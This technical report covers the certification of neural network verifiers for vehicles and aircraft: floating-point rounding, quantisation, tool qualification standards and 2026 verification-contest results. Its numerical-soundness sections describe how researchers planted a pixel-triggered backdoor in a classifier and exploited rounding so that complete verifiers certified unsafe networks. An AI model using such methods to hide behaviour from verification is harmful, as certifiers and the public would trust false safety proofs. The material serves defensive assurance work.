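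The next step is to run the verifier on a random sample of the properties the safety case needs. If it settles 60 out of 100, it would probably settle between 50% and 70% of the full set. That estimate is accurate enough to decide whether to continue, retrain the network or choose a narrower property. The sample has to be random because a developer who picks clear, well-lit photographs will get too high a figure.

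The developer can also use the sample to estimate the total running time. Suppose the full set has 10,000 properties. The verifier settles 90% of them in two seconds each and runs to the 1,000-second limit on each of the others. The settled properties take five hours, and the undecided ones take more than 11 days. If the developer lowers the limit to 100 seconds, the undecided ones take just over a day, and the sample will show how many proofs this would lose.

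Repeating the trial at several radii, up to the largest the safety case requires, is also worthwhile because the share of settled properties can fall sharply from one radius to the next.

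## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed network

A verifier proves properties of a mathematical function, but the car or aircraft runs a program that only approximates that function. Under EASA's guidance, applicants verify the network again after converting it, but a proof can fail to hold for the deployed program even if nobody meant to change the network.

### Rounding and the order of additions

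Computers usually store a network's values as *floating-point* numbers, which have an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision (32 bits), the usual default for neural networks, has 24 of these digits, and double precision has 53. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

In single precision, a computer can store every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but above that only every second one. It rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so the sum from the first section, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, comes to 0 instead of 1. Double precision gets this sum right but fails in the same way at 2^53.

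The order of operations also affects the result. If the computer subtracts first, single precision gives (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines a *reduction order* as the sequence in which a computer combines pairs of terms until one number is left. Three terms can be grouped in three ways, and ten terms in more than 34 million. A unit in a large network may add thousands of terms, and a graphics card splits this work among many cores, so the grouping can differ between two cards or between two runs on the same card.

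A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds its results. The SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a case in which it falls in single precision. For x = 15 the output is 0.9375, but for x ≈ 15.000003 it is about 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A network proved never to predict a longer bearing life as vibration increases could therefore do so on the real device. A violation this small wouldn't matter to a maintenance engineer, but it would still make the property false as stated.

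### How a valid-looking proof can fail

There are three main ways in which numerical details can undermine a proof:

- *Solver error*: the verifier's own arithmetic goes wrong, so its answer is false even for the ideal network.
- *Deployment mismatch*: the verifier bounds the ideal network correctly, but the deployed program rounds differently and produces an output outside those bounds.
- *A changed network*: someone converts, compiles or quantises the network, and the result no longer computes the same function.

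Programming bugs in the verifier can also produce false proofs, and independent proof checking helps to catch them.

### Early attacks on verifiers

The first systematic attacks targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. These solvers work in floating point, so their answers are not exact.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained one network on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs, without planting anything in either. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the permitted neighbourhood of each dimmed image for an image that the network mislabelled.

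They repeated the search for five common ways of computing a *convolution*, the operation that applies small filters across an image. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, and matrix multiplication on a graphics card for only eight. A proof about the same weights could therefore be false for one implementation and, as far as the search showed, true for another.

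This experiment doesn't isolate solver error, since some of the discrepancy came from the programs that ran the networks. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 originals robust, but none of the dimmed versions. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to fool CROWN.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network changed its label. The permitted radius was 0.1, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor from any test image, and MIPVerify should have reported that 100% of the images were vulnerable or already mislabelled. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the clean network. The network and the solver both used double precision, so matching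 their precision didn't prevent the error.

Zombori and colleagues defended against their attack by changing every weight at random by a tiny fraction of its value. With changes of up to a billionth, the clean classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The changes disabled the backdoor about half the time. In a network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now found it for 98.3% of the test images. They suggest that an authority could approve the altered network instead of the original, because the approval would still be valid if the change had disabled the backdoor. They claim only that the defence works against their own attack, and they expect other attacks to be possible.

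### What changed afterwards

The strongest verifiers now rely mainly on bound propagation, which avoids the solver errors that Zombori's team exploited. But α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks, and it needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some contest benchmarks.

A verifier that propagates bounds also has to round its own results. To stay sound, it can use *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the exact value always lies between them. Double precision without outward rounding makes the rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than in single precision, but it doesn't guarantee that a bound is correct. Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that a significant gap remains between the soundness of verification algorithms in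 theory and their implementation in floating point. An assessor therefore can't assume that a verifier with a sound algorithm rounds outward.

### Correct bounds on the wrong computation

Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds can miss outputs that the deployed program produces. Szász and colleagues call bounds *theoretically sound* if they contain the network's exact output, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

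The sum from the beginning of this section shows why. Suppose a verifier with outward rounding computes (2^24 − 2^24) + 1. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. The deployed program computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in single precision and gets 0. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but its bounds exclude the actual output.

If the verifier uses the program's order and precision, it bounds 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, the nearest numbers it can store. After the subtraction, the result lies between 0 and 2, a range that includes the program's answer of 0. A double-precision verifier would do worse despite its greater precision, because it would compute exactly 1 in either order and miss the 0.

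If the order of arithmetic operations can vary between runs, the verifier has to allow for every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness therefore takes much more computation.

Szász's team also tested well-known verifiers on networks with planted behaviours that depended on details of the environment where the network ran, such as numerical precision or order of operations. Every verifier missed at least two of these behaviours, so none of them is practically sound. But the team built the networks maliciously, so the result doesn't measure how often proofs fail for ordinary networks.

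### Honestly trained networks

In an honestly trained network, rounding usually moves the scores only slightly. A proof of robustness can then fail only if the correct label's lead over another label is very small somewhere in the region. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the largest lead they overcame was 0.00032, and they had to adjust each image's brightness to get that close to the decision boundary.

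If the smallest leads in the neighbourhoods of the 6,604 proven photographs from the CIFAR-10 example were spread evenly between 0 and 5, we would expect fewer than one to be below 0.00032. The real leads won't be spread evenly, but the estimate suggests that rounding puts few of the proofs at risk.

Zombori's weight changes also suggest that ordinary networks are insensitive to such details. When the team changed the clean classifier's weights by up to a millionth, MIPVerify gave the same result for every test image. With changes of up to a thousandth, the reported error fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. However, this was only one small network.

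An attacker who can alter a listed photograph only within its radius also has less freedom than Jia and Rinard, who chose the original image too. Their attack would be more relevant to a system that runs a verifier on each new image to decide whether to trust the network's label.

For a network that the developer trained and runs in single precision, rounding therefore seems much less likely to cause an accident than fog or a poorly chosen perturbation radius. I would not extend this judgement to weights from an untrusted supplier or a public download, because someone may have planted a backdoor in them. Lower precision also needs separate treatment, because the 16-bit format bfloat16 has only eight significant bits and rounding can change a value by up to about 0.4%.

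### Conversion, compilation and quantisation

Most verifiers read a network from a file in ONNX, a standard exchange format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. A developer who proves a property of the ONNX file still has to show that the file matches both the original network and the one in the product.

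An ONNX file doesn't specify the order of additions. The ONNX documentation doesn't define every operation mathematically, and it describes convolution in only one sentence. A working group is preparing an ONNX profile for safety-related systems, which may fix some of these gaps.

Software can change the network again when it prepares it to run. It might merge a layer that computes wx + b with a later one that multiplies by a and adds c, since

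a(wx + b) + c = (aw)x + (ab + c)

The original and merged networks are equal in exact arithmetic, but the merged network stores rounded values of aw and ab + c. The software may also use a different convolution algorithm for each workload. Jia and Rinard's results show that a particular counterexample can exist with one algorithm but not with another.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between platforms when researchers repeated the same training run, and a 6% difference when they compared whole image-recognition pipelines. The first figure includes the effects of training and the second includes those of camera noise and image processing, so neither measures the effect of rounding on a fixed network. But the 6% figure suggests that an assessor should check the code that resizes and adjusts images before they reach the network, because a proof about the network alone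 doesn't cover that code.

Quantisation makes larger changes. Suppose a developer stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, in steps of 1/128. The weight 0.0371 from the aviation example becomes 5/128, or about 0.0391, an increase of 5%. If all 3,072 weights into a unit rose by this much and every input were 1, the sum would rise by about 6. In practice most of the changes cancel out, but the developer can't assume this in a proof. A proof about the original network therefore establishes little about the quantised one unless the developer also bounds the difference between them.

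### Verifying the quantised network directly

The developer can instead verify the quantised network. In a *fixed-point* format, every number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits, four of them for the fraction, the values run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16.

Fixed-point addition is exact unless the result is out of range, so the order usually makes no difference. The order can matter if the hardware *saturates*, replacing any result that is too large with the maximum. With a maximum of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, whereas 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Developers can avoid this by adding the numbers in a wider format. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 products of two 8-bit numbers.

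*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification remains NP-complete, as it is with exact numbers, when the network uses a fixed quantised arithmetic. An earlier result that suggested quantised networks were harder to verify concerned a more general problem, in which properties can refer to individual bits and the arithmetic is specified separately from the network.

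According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifying integer networks requires different representations from those used in mainstream verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. Existing methods for these networks use integer programming or bit-level solvers. A developer who chooses quantisation to avoid rounding problems may therefore be unable to use the fastest verifiers.

### Checking counterexamples in the contest

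VNN-COMP's organizers have to deal with rounding whenever a tool reports a counterexample. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample that broke the input or output limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. This made the permitted region slightly larger, so one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the original region, and both could count as correct.

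Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The organizers run each counterexample in one version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX networks, on an ordinary processor. The input must satisfy the original limits exactly. There are then two ways for the counterexample to earn full points:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is "correct". The organizers can use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.
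- If the output misses a violation by at most 10^−4, it is "correct with tolerance". The tool avoids a penalty, but the organizers can't use the result against another tool's proof.

Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.5 and a tool submits an input as a counterexample, but ONNX Runtime gives y = 1.49995 for it. The exact output might be slightly above 1.5, so the organizers give the tool the benefit of the doubt. But they don't treat a rival's proof as false, because the output from ONNX Runtime doesn't violate the property.

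Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output may differ from the exact value that many verifiers try to bound. Fixing the ONNX Runtime version makes the contest's decisions reproducible, but a borderline case could have a different result with another version or processor.

A developer can test counterexamples on the product itself, which is a better reference than the contest has. If a counterexample makes the network fail on the verifier's computer but not on the vehicle's, the developer shouldn't simply discard it. The network is still very close to a wrong answer on that input, and a software update could make it fail on the vehicle too.

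### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies. None of them covers every problem at low cost.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding in the verifier | Solver error | Extra computation; may miss outputs if the product uses another order |
| Exact arithmetic in the verifier | Solver error | Probably too slow for large networks; products don't run exact networks |
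| Deterministic execution | Variation between runs | Can be slower; the verifier still has to model the chosen computation |
| Matching precision and order, with outward rounding | Deployment mismatch | Ties the proof to one implementation |
| An error margin | Solver error and deployment mismatch | Fewer proofs; someone has to justify the size of the margin |
| A quantised network, verified directly | Rounding and order | Fewer tools; possible loss of accuracy; overflow |
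| Verifying the program's code | Differences between the network and its code | Current tools can't handle most networks |

Deterministic execution is a sensible first step, because otherwise the developer can't say which computation the proof should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues report that PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice of algorithm, but ONNX Runtime does not. However, a deterministic program can still produce results that differ from the verifier's every time.

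Verifying the code would be the most direct solution. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

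Jia and Rinard suggest a different use of quantisation, to round away the program's errors. If a layer's inputs and weights are all multiples of 1/16, every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the program's error is less than 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the product then agree even if they add in different orders.

### Calculating an error margin

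For an existing floating-point network, an error margin is often the most practical remedy. Suppose that each score in the deployed network differs from the ideal score by at most D throughout the region. The correct label's score could fall by D while another rises by D, so the verifier has to prove

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 2D for every label j ≠ c

instead of only showing that the difference is positive. The developer can do this by subtracting 2D from the correct label's score before verification. A complete verifier may otherwise stop as soon as its lower limit is barely above zero, even if the real lead is much larger.

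The hard part is finding D. *TAO* (2025) gives a worst-case bound for adding n numbers one after another. If s is the exact sum of x₁ to x_n and ŝ is the computed sum, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u) · Σ|x_i|

where u is the largest relative rounding error in one operation, 2^−24 in single precision. The same bound holds for any order of additions, because no number goes through more than n − 1 of them.

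For 3,072 terms in single precision, the error is at most 0.018% of Σ|x_i|, or 0.018 if the absolute values add up to 100. The developer also has to allow for rounding in the multiplications and for the way later layers amplify earlier errors. The final D may be far larger than any error that occurs in practice, and the larger it is, the fewer properties can be proved. If the deployed network adds 3,072 terms entirely in bfloat16, the formula doesn't apply, because it requires (n − 1)u to be less than 1 and here it is about 12.

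The developer could measure the difference on many inputs instead, which would usually give a much smaller D. But the result would then be partly statistical, and the safety case should describe it that way.

Proving the property at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed doesn't directly limit how far rounding can move the output, even if the verifier is sound, so the calculation is still needed. Jia and Rinard give the example of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. They warn that this guarantees nothing if the verifier itself is numerically unsound.

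### Evidence to request

An assessor doesn't need to repeat the numerical analysis, but should be able to trace the proof to the product. I would ask the developer for:

- *The files.* Cryptographic hashes of the network that the verifier read and the one in the product, with a record of every conversion between them.
- *The verifier's arithmetic.* Its precision, whether it rounds outward, and any solver tolerances. Jia and Rinard recommend that the developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.
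- *The product's arithmetic.* The processor, library versions, numerical formats and convolution algorithms, and whether the order of operations is fixed. Repeated runs on the same inputs should give identical bits if the developer claims that execution is deterministic.
- *The margin.* The value of D, how the developer derived it, and how many proofs still succeed with it.
- *Results from the product's hardware.* The outputs for every test image at the centre of a proof and every reported counterexample, compared with the outputs from the verified file.
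- *The origin of the weights.* If an outside party supplied them, the developer should explain how it looked for planted behaviour.

The comparison on the product's hardware takes little effort and can expose a wrong file or a faulty conversion, but it covers only the inputs that the developer runs. If the developer can't justify a margin or match the arithmetic, the assessor can still accept the proof as evidence about the ideal network, but the claim about the product then rests on testing.

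## Qualifying a verifier as a source of certification evidence

A proof can match the deployed network in every numerical detail and still be wrong because the verifier has a bug. Engineers have long had the same problem with code generators and test tools, and they address it through *tool qualification*, in which the developer justifies trusting a tool for one stated use.

A tool needs qualification when its output replaces or reduces an activity that the standard would otherwise require, and nobody checks that output. An engineer who runs every required test and uses a verifier only to look for extra counterexamples doesn't need to qualify it. The verifier does need qualification if the engineer skips 10,000 required noise tests because it reported 10,000 proofs that nobody checks.

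### DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has three criteria for classifying a tool:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. An automatic code generator is an example.
2. The tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some *other* verification or development activity.
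3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer uses its results only for the activity that it automates.

DO-330, the companion standard on tools, defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The level depends on the criterion and on the assurance level of the software:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
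| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier reads the network without changing it, so criterion 1 doesn't apply. A developer may retrain the network on the verifier's counterexamples, but then has to verify the new network.

The choice between criteria 2 and 3 depends on how the developer uses the proofs. Suppose a verifier proves that a network never predicts more than 5,000 hours of remaining life for a bearing. If the proof only replaces tests of that limit, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also leaves out the code that would reject larger predictions, criterion 2 applies, because a false proof would then have led the developer to omit a safeguard.

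This distinction currently makes no difference for airborne systems, because EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324 cover them only up to level C, where both criteria lead to TQL-5. It would matter if aviation authorities later accepted networks at level A or B.

At TQL-5, an aircraft supplier states what the tool must do and in what environment, then shows by testing that it does so. The supplier doesn't have to show how the tool was designed or coded. TQL-4 also calls for requirements for the tool itself and tests against them, which is difficult without help from its authors. A supplier could therefore plausibly qualify a university's verifier on its own at TQL-5, but would struggle at TQL-4.

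These rules are for conventional software. Until ED-324 is published, an applicant has to agree with the authority on how they apply to a proof about a network.

### What DO-333 adds

DO-333, the formal methods supplement, requires the developer to justify the mathematical method as well as the tool. There are three parts to this.

*The notation must have a precise meaning.* Ladner and colleagues report that the original VNN-LIB format for properties had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Two verifiers could in principle read the same file as two different properties. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and shared parsers, but a tool can still use its own parser. The one in Agate, one of the 2026 entries, couldn't handle strict inequalities such as y < 1.

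*The method must be sound.* Bound propagation and branch and bound meet this condition, since researchers have published proofs that they never miss an output. The conformal methods in NNV and n2v and the search in SobolBox don't meet it. They can return a false "unsat" even when the program has no bugs, so testing can't fix this.

*The developer must state and justify every assumption.* One assumption concerns rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered the contest on a machine with a GPU. A developer who needs that guarantee has to run PyRAT without the GPU, and may then get fewer proofs than the contest results suggest.

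DO-333 still requires some testing on the target computer, however much the developer proves. DO-330 also still applies, because a program that implements a sound method can have bugs.

### ISO 26262 Part 8

The automotive rules reach a similar result in three steps.

The developer first assesses *tool impact*, which is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce nor hide an error, and TI2 otherwise. A verifier whose proofs serve as safety evidence is TI2, because a false proof could hide an error.

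The next measure, *tool error detection*, is how likely the developer is to prevent or notice a malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

The two ratings then give a *tool confidence level*. TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 requires the most. For a verifier, the result depends almost entirely on how the developer uses it:

| How the developer uses the verifier | Plausible rating | Confidence level |
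|---|---|---|
| A separate, trusted program checks every proof | TI2, TD1 | TCL1 |
| A second verifier proves the same properties | TI2, TD2 | TCL2 |
| The developer relies on one verifier | TI2, TD3 | TCL3 |

The middle option, confirming a proof with a second verifier, has two weaknesses. SuperSimple, the basic contest entry, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so one bug could make both tools produce the same false proof. A second verifier may also fail to prove the hardest properties. In the benchmark of networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and the next best tool proved 22, so that tool left at least five of the 27 unproved.

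ISO 26262 Part 8 lists four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of its development process, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, it highly recommends the last two. Research groups don't usually develop verifiers under a safety standard, so validation is the realistic choice.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

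The contest is a large public test of verifiers, but it was not designed to qualify them. In the regular track, the organizers penalized answers from eight of the 13 tools. A tool incurs a penalty if it claims a proof that another tool's valid counterexample contradicts, or if it claims a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. An assessor should worry mainly about false proofs, because a bad counterexample is easy to detect.

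Ladner and colleagues publish one combined count for each tool. The last column of the table shows what we can infer from the other results.

| Tool | Penalized answers | Where | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Mostly bad counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere | Unclear |
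| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | Unclear |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | Probably false "unsat" answers |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | A bad counterexample |

Agate's author, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples, which he has since fixed. This fits the results, since the organizers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, while other tools found more than 1,000. But the bug may not explain all the penalties. On the power-grid problems, Agate was penalized on 15 of the 69 properties. α,β-CROWN had proved 62 of the 69, so at least eight of Agate's penalties were for claiming violations of properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. If those proofs are correct, there was no valid counterexample for the bug to corrupt.

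α,β-CROWN's penalty was on a problem for which no tool had an accepted answer. The organizers can penalize a proof only if someone has a valid counterexample, so α,β-CROWN must have submitted an invalid counterexample.

The scoring can reward an unsupported answer. On the cGAN problems, the organizers credited SobolBox with nine proofs, more than any other tool, although its author says that its "unsat" answers are unsound. The ninth proof counted as correct because nobody refuted it.

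NeuralSAT is the case an assessor would most want to resolve. All eight of its penalties on SoundnessBench were for properties that are false, so each could have been for either a false proof or a bad counterexample. The organizers have put each tool's raw answers online, so a company that wants to use NeuralSAT can check which it reported.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no penalties, although false proofs that nobody refuted wouldn't have earned any.

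### Tests with known answers

A better test uses properties already known to be true or false. SAT ReLU, the set of 100 artificial problems that Manino contributed to the contest, does this with logic puzzles.

Each problem starts with a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables and a known answer. Half of the formulas have a solution. Manino translates each formula into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A valid counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists only if the formula has a solution.

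SAT ReLU is limited as a test for false proofs because many of its counterexamples are easy to find. Verifiers often run a quick attack before attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN refuted each of the 50 false properties in less than half a second, so it probably made little or no use of its proof method on them.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by hiding the counterexamples. Their method works as follows:

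1. They take an example x₀ and choose a random point within the permitted radius ε as the future counterexample, along with a random wrong label.
2. They train the network to give the wrong label at that point. The wrong label needs to win by only a small margin, because a large lead would make the point easier to find.
3. At the same time, they attack the network and train it to give the right label at every point the attack finds. These two goals conflict, and training on only the newest attack points tended to undo earlier progress, so they keep the points from several recent rounds.
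4. They run a stronger attack on the finished network and discard every problem whose counterexample it finds. They also discard those where the planted point didn't end up with the wrong label.

The resulting set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary examples with no planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume every property is false. Zhou and colleagues used the set to find real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They were partly testing their own work, since one of them, Huan Zhang, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

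The contest uses a smaller set of the same kind. In 2026 it had 60 properties, and several tools proved 14 of them. These are the results for both sets, as properties proven, refuted and penalized:

| Tool | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 |
| Bright | 50 / 50 / 0 | – |
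| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 |

SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with a standard attack. It found none of the 45 in SoundnessBench, which suggests that they are well hidden. α,β-CROWN found all 45, but its team proposed the benchmark and knew how it worked.

CORA's result is arguably better evidence of soundness than α,β-CROWN's, although CORA solved far fewer problems. CORA found no counterexamples, so no early attack ended a run before the proof attempt, and it still didn't report any of the 45 false properties as proved. However, it may have run out of time on them.

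Passing such a test is weak evidence by itself. If a verifier is tested on 50 false properties and proves none of them, we can be 95% confident only that it would wrongly prove less than about 6% of similar ones. With 206 false properties, the limit falls to 1.4%. At that error rate, the verifier would still wrongly certify about 15 of the roughly 1,092 photographs that have a counterexample nearby for the CIFAR-10 classifier in the first section. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 false properties.

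The calculation also assumes that the test problems resemble the real ones. SAT ReLU contains no convolutions, so a verifier could solve every problem correctly and still have a bug in the code that handles them. A developer qualifying a verifier should list the layer types, sizes and properties in the project, then plant counterexamples in networks of that kind. They should also generate new problems, because the contest problems are public and anyone could have tuned a tool to them.

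### ACT's 200 proofs

The contest gives an assessor little help in judging a surprising proof. In 2026, for example, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111.

ACT may have a much better way to bound these networks, or it may have a bug. The scoring can't distinguish the two. Filtering had removed the easily refuted properties, and no tool refuted any of the rest, so a program that printed "unsat" 200 times without reading the files would have received the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

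In 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for this whole benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues write that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This precedent is not evidence of a bug in ACT.

ACT's other results don't settle the question either. On the distribution-shift problems, it proved all 64 properties that hold and received penalties on seven of the eight that don't. Either false proofs or bad counterexamples would produce this pattern. ACT also compares sample runs of a network with its computed bounds, which is a sensible way to catch large errors. It didn't take part in SoundnessBench.

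A valid counterexample to any of the 200 properties would show that ACT has a bug. Independent proofs of the properties that only ACT has proved would support its result. Until either exists, an assessor should treat those properties as undecided.

### A verifier written by an AI assistant

Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the regular track, and nobody refuted any of them.

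Some approaches to qualification rely on evidence of how people developed the tool, such as plans, requirements, reviews and records that link each piece of code to a purpose. If an assistant wrote most of the code in two months, much of that evidence may never have existed. Someone could write the requirements afterwards and review the code against them, but this would use up much of the time the assistant saved.

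However, Vibecheck's origin doesn't in itself prevent qualification at TQL-5, because the developer only has to show that the tool works in its intended use. The same is true of validation under ISO 26262. Vibecheck is also at less of a disadvantage to other research tools than it seems, since students and professors rarely keep certification records either. Agate's bug was introduced at the last minute, and Shriver says he has since improved his tests to catch such errors.

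Vibecheck might have more trouble with DO-333. Its developers describe part of it as a "(maybe new)" solver for branch and bound. If they aren't sure whether the algorithm is new, they can't cite a published soundness proof, so someone has to work out exactly what the solver does and write one.

Passing tests is also weaker evidence about a program if its author kept changing it until it passed them. Human programmers can do this too, but an assistant can go through hundreds of versions in a day. Test problems that the assistant has never had access to are therefore especially important for a tool like Vibecheck.

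### Versions and settings

Qualification covers one version of a tool, with stated settings, on a stated kind of computer. The contest results often come from a different version or setup. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, publishes a separate version for the contest and tells users to use the main version for everything else. A company that follows this advice can't directly use the contest results as evidence about the version it runs.

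NeuralSAT has the same version identifier in the 2026 report as in the previous year's, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues. Either the developers entered the same code twice or one of the reports is out of date, and a company would need to know which before relying on either set of results.

Qualification also has to cover the software a verifier depends on. α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch and CUDA and sometimes calls Gurobi. CORA and NNV need MATLAB. An update to any of these could change a verifier's answers, so the developer has to use fixed versions and repeat the tests after every change.

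No team mentions tool qualification in its tool description for the 2026 contest. A company may have qualified a verifier for its own project without announcing it, but a developer shouldn't expect to download a verifier with the qualification evidence already prepared.

### Checking the proof instead of the tool

The developer can avoid most of these difficulties if the verifier outputs a *proof certificate*, a written proof of its result that a much simpler program can check.

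The small network from the section on methods shows how this works. Its output is y = a − b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the property is y ≤ 0.6 for x from −1 to 1. A certificate could consist of two cases:

- *The first unit is off.* Then a = 0. Since b ≥ 0, y is at most 0. A counterexample needs y > 0.6, so there isn't one here.
- *The first unit is on.* Then a = x. Since b ≥ x − 0.5, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Again, there is no counterexample.

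The checker must confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network's definition, and that adding the inequalities gives a contradiction. It doesn't have to do the hard part of verification, which is finding the case split and choosing the inequalities.

In a larger network, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and checks that the sum is impossible, such as 0 > 0.1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof. If the verifier's multipliers are slightly off, the check either still succeeds or fails visibly.

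Proof checking also changes which tool needs qualification. Under DO-178C, the checker needs qualification instead of the verifier, because the developer now checks the verifier's output. Under ISO 26262, the verifier can drop to TCL1, which requires no qualification. It no longer matters whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the verifier, or whether it contains bugs, as long as the checker accepts its proofs.

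In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou. On ACAS Xu networks, they obtained proofs in almost all cases and reported very little extra running time. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods work only with a specific verifier and so can't test most of the others. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT, address this problem with a common format that records the tree of on/off cases, so that one checker can serve several verifiers.

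Another difficulty is that many verifiers save time by analysing a simplified network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) split the proof certificate into two parts. One shows that the simplified network has the property, and the other shows that the simplification covers everything the original network can do.

Certificates can be very large. If a proof has 100,000 cases and each needs 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the file is 800 megabytes. With 100,000 multipliers per case, it is 80 gigabytes. A verifier can leave out the multipliers and record only the cases, but then the checker has to solve a linear program for each case, which makes the checker slower and more complicated.

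Transformers are even harder, because the checker needs a justified inequality for every product and exponential, which means more code to trust. ACT's 200 proofs are about transformers, for which certificates would be especially useful but are especially hard to produce.

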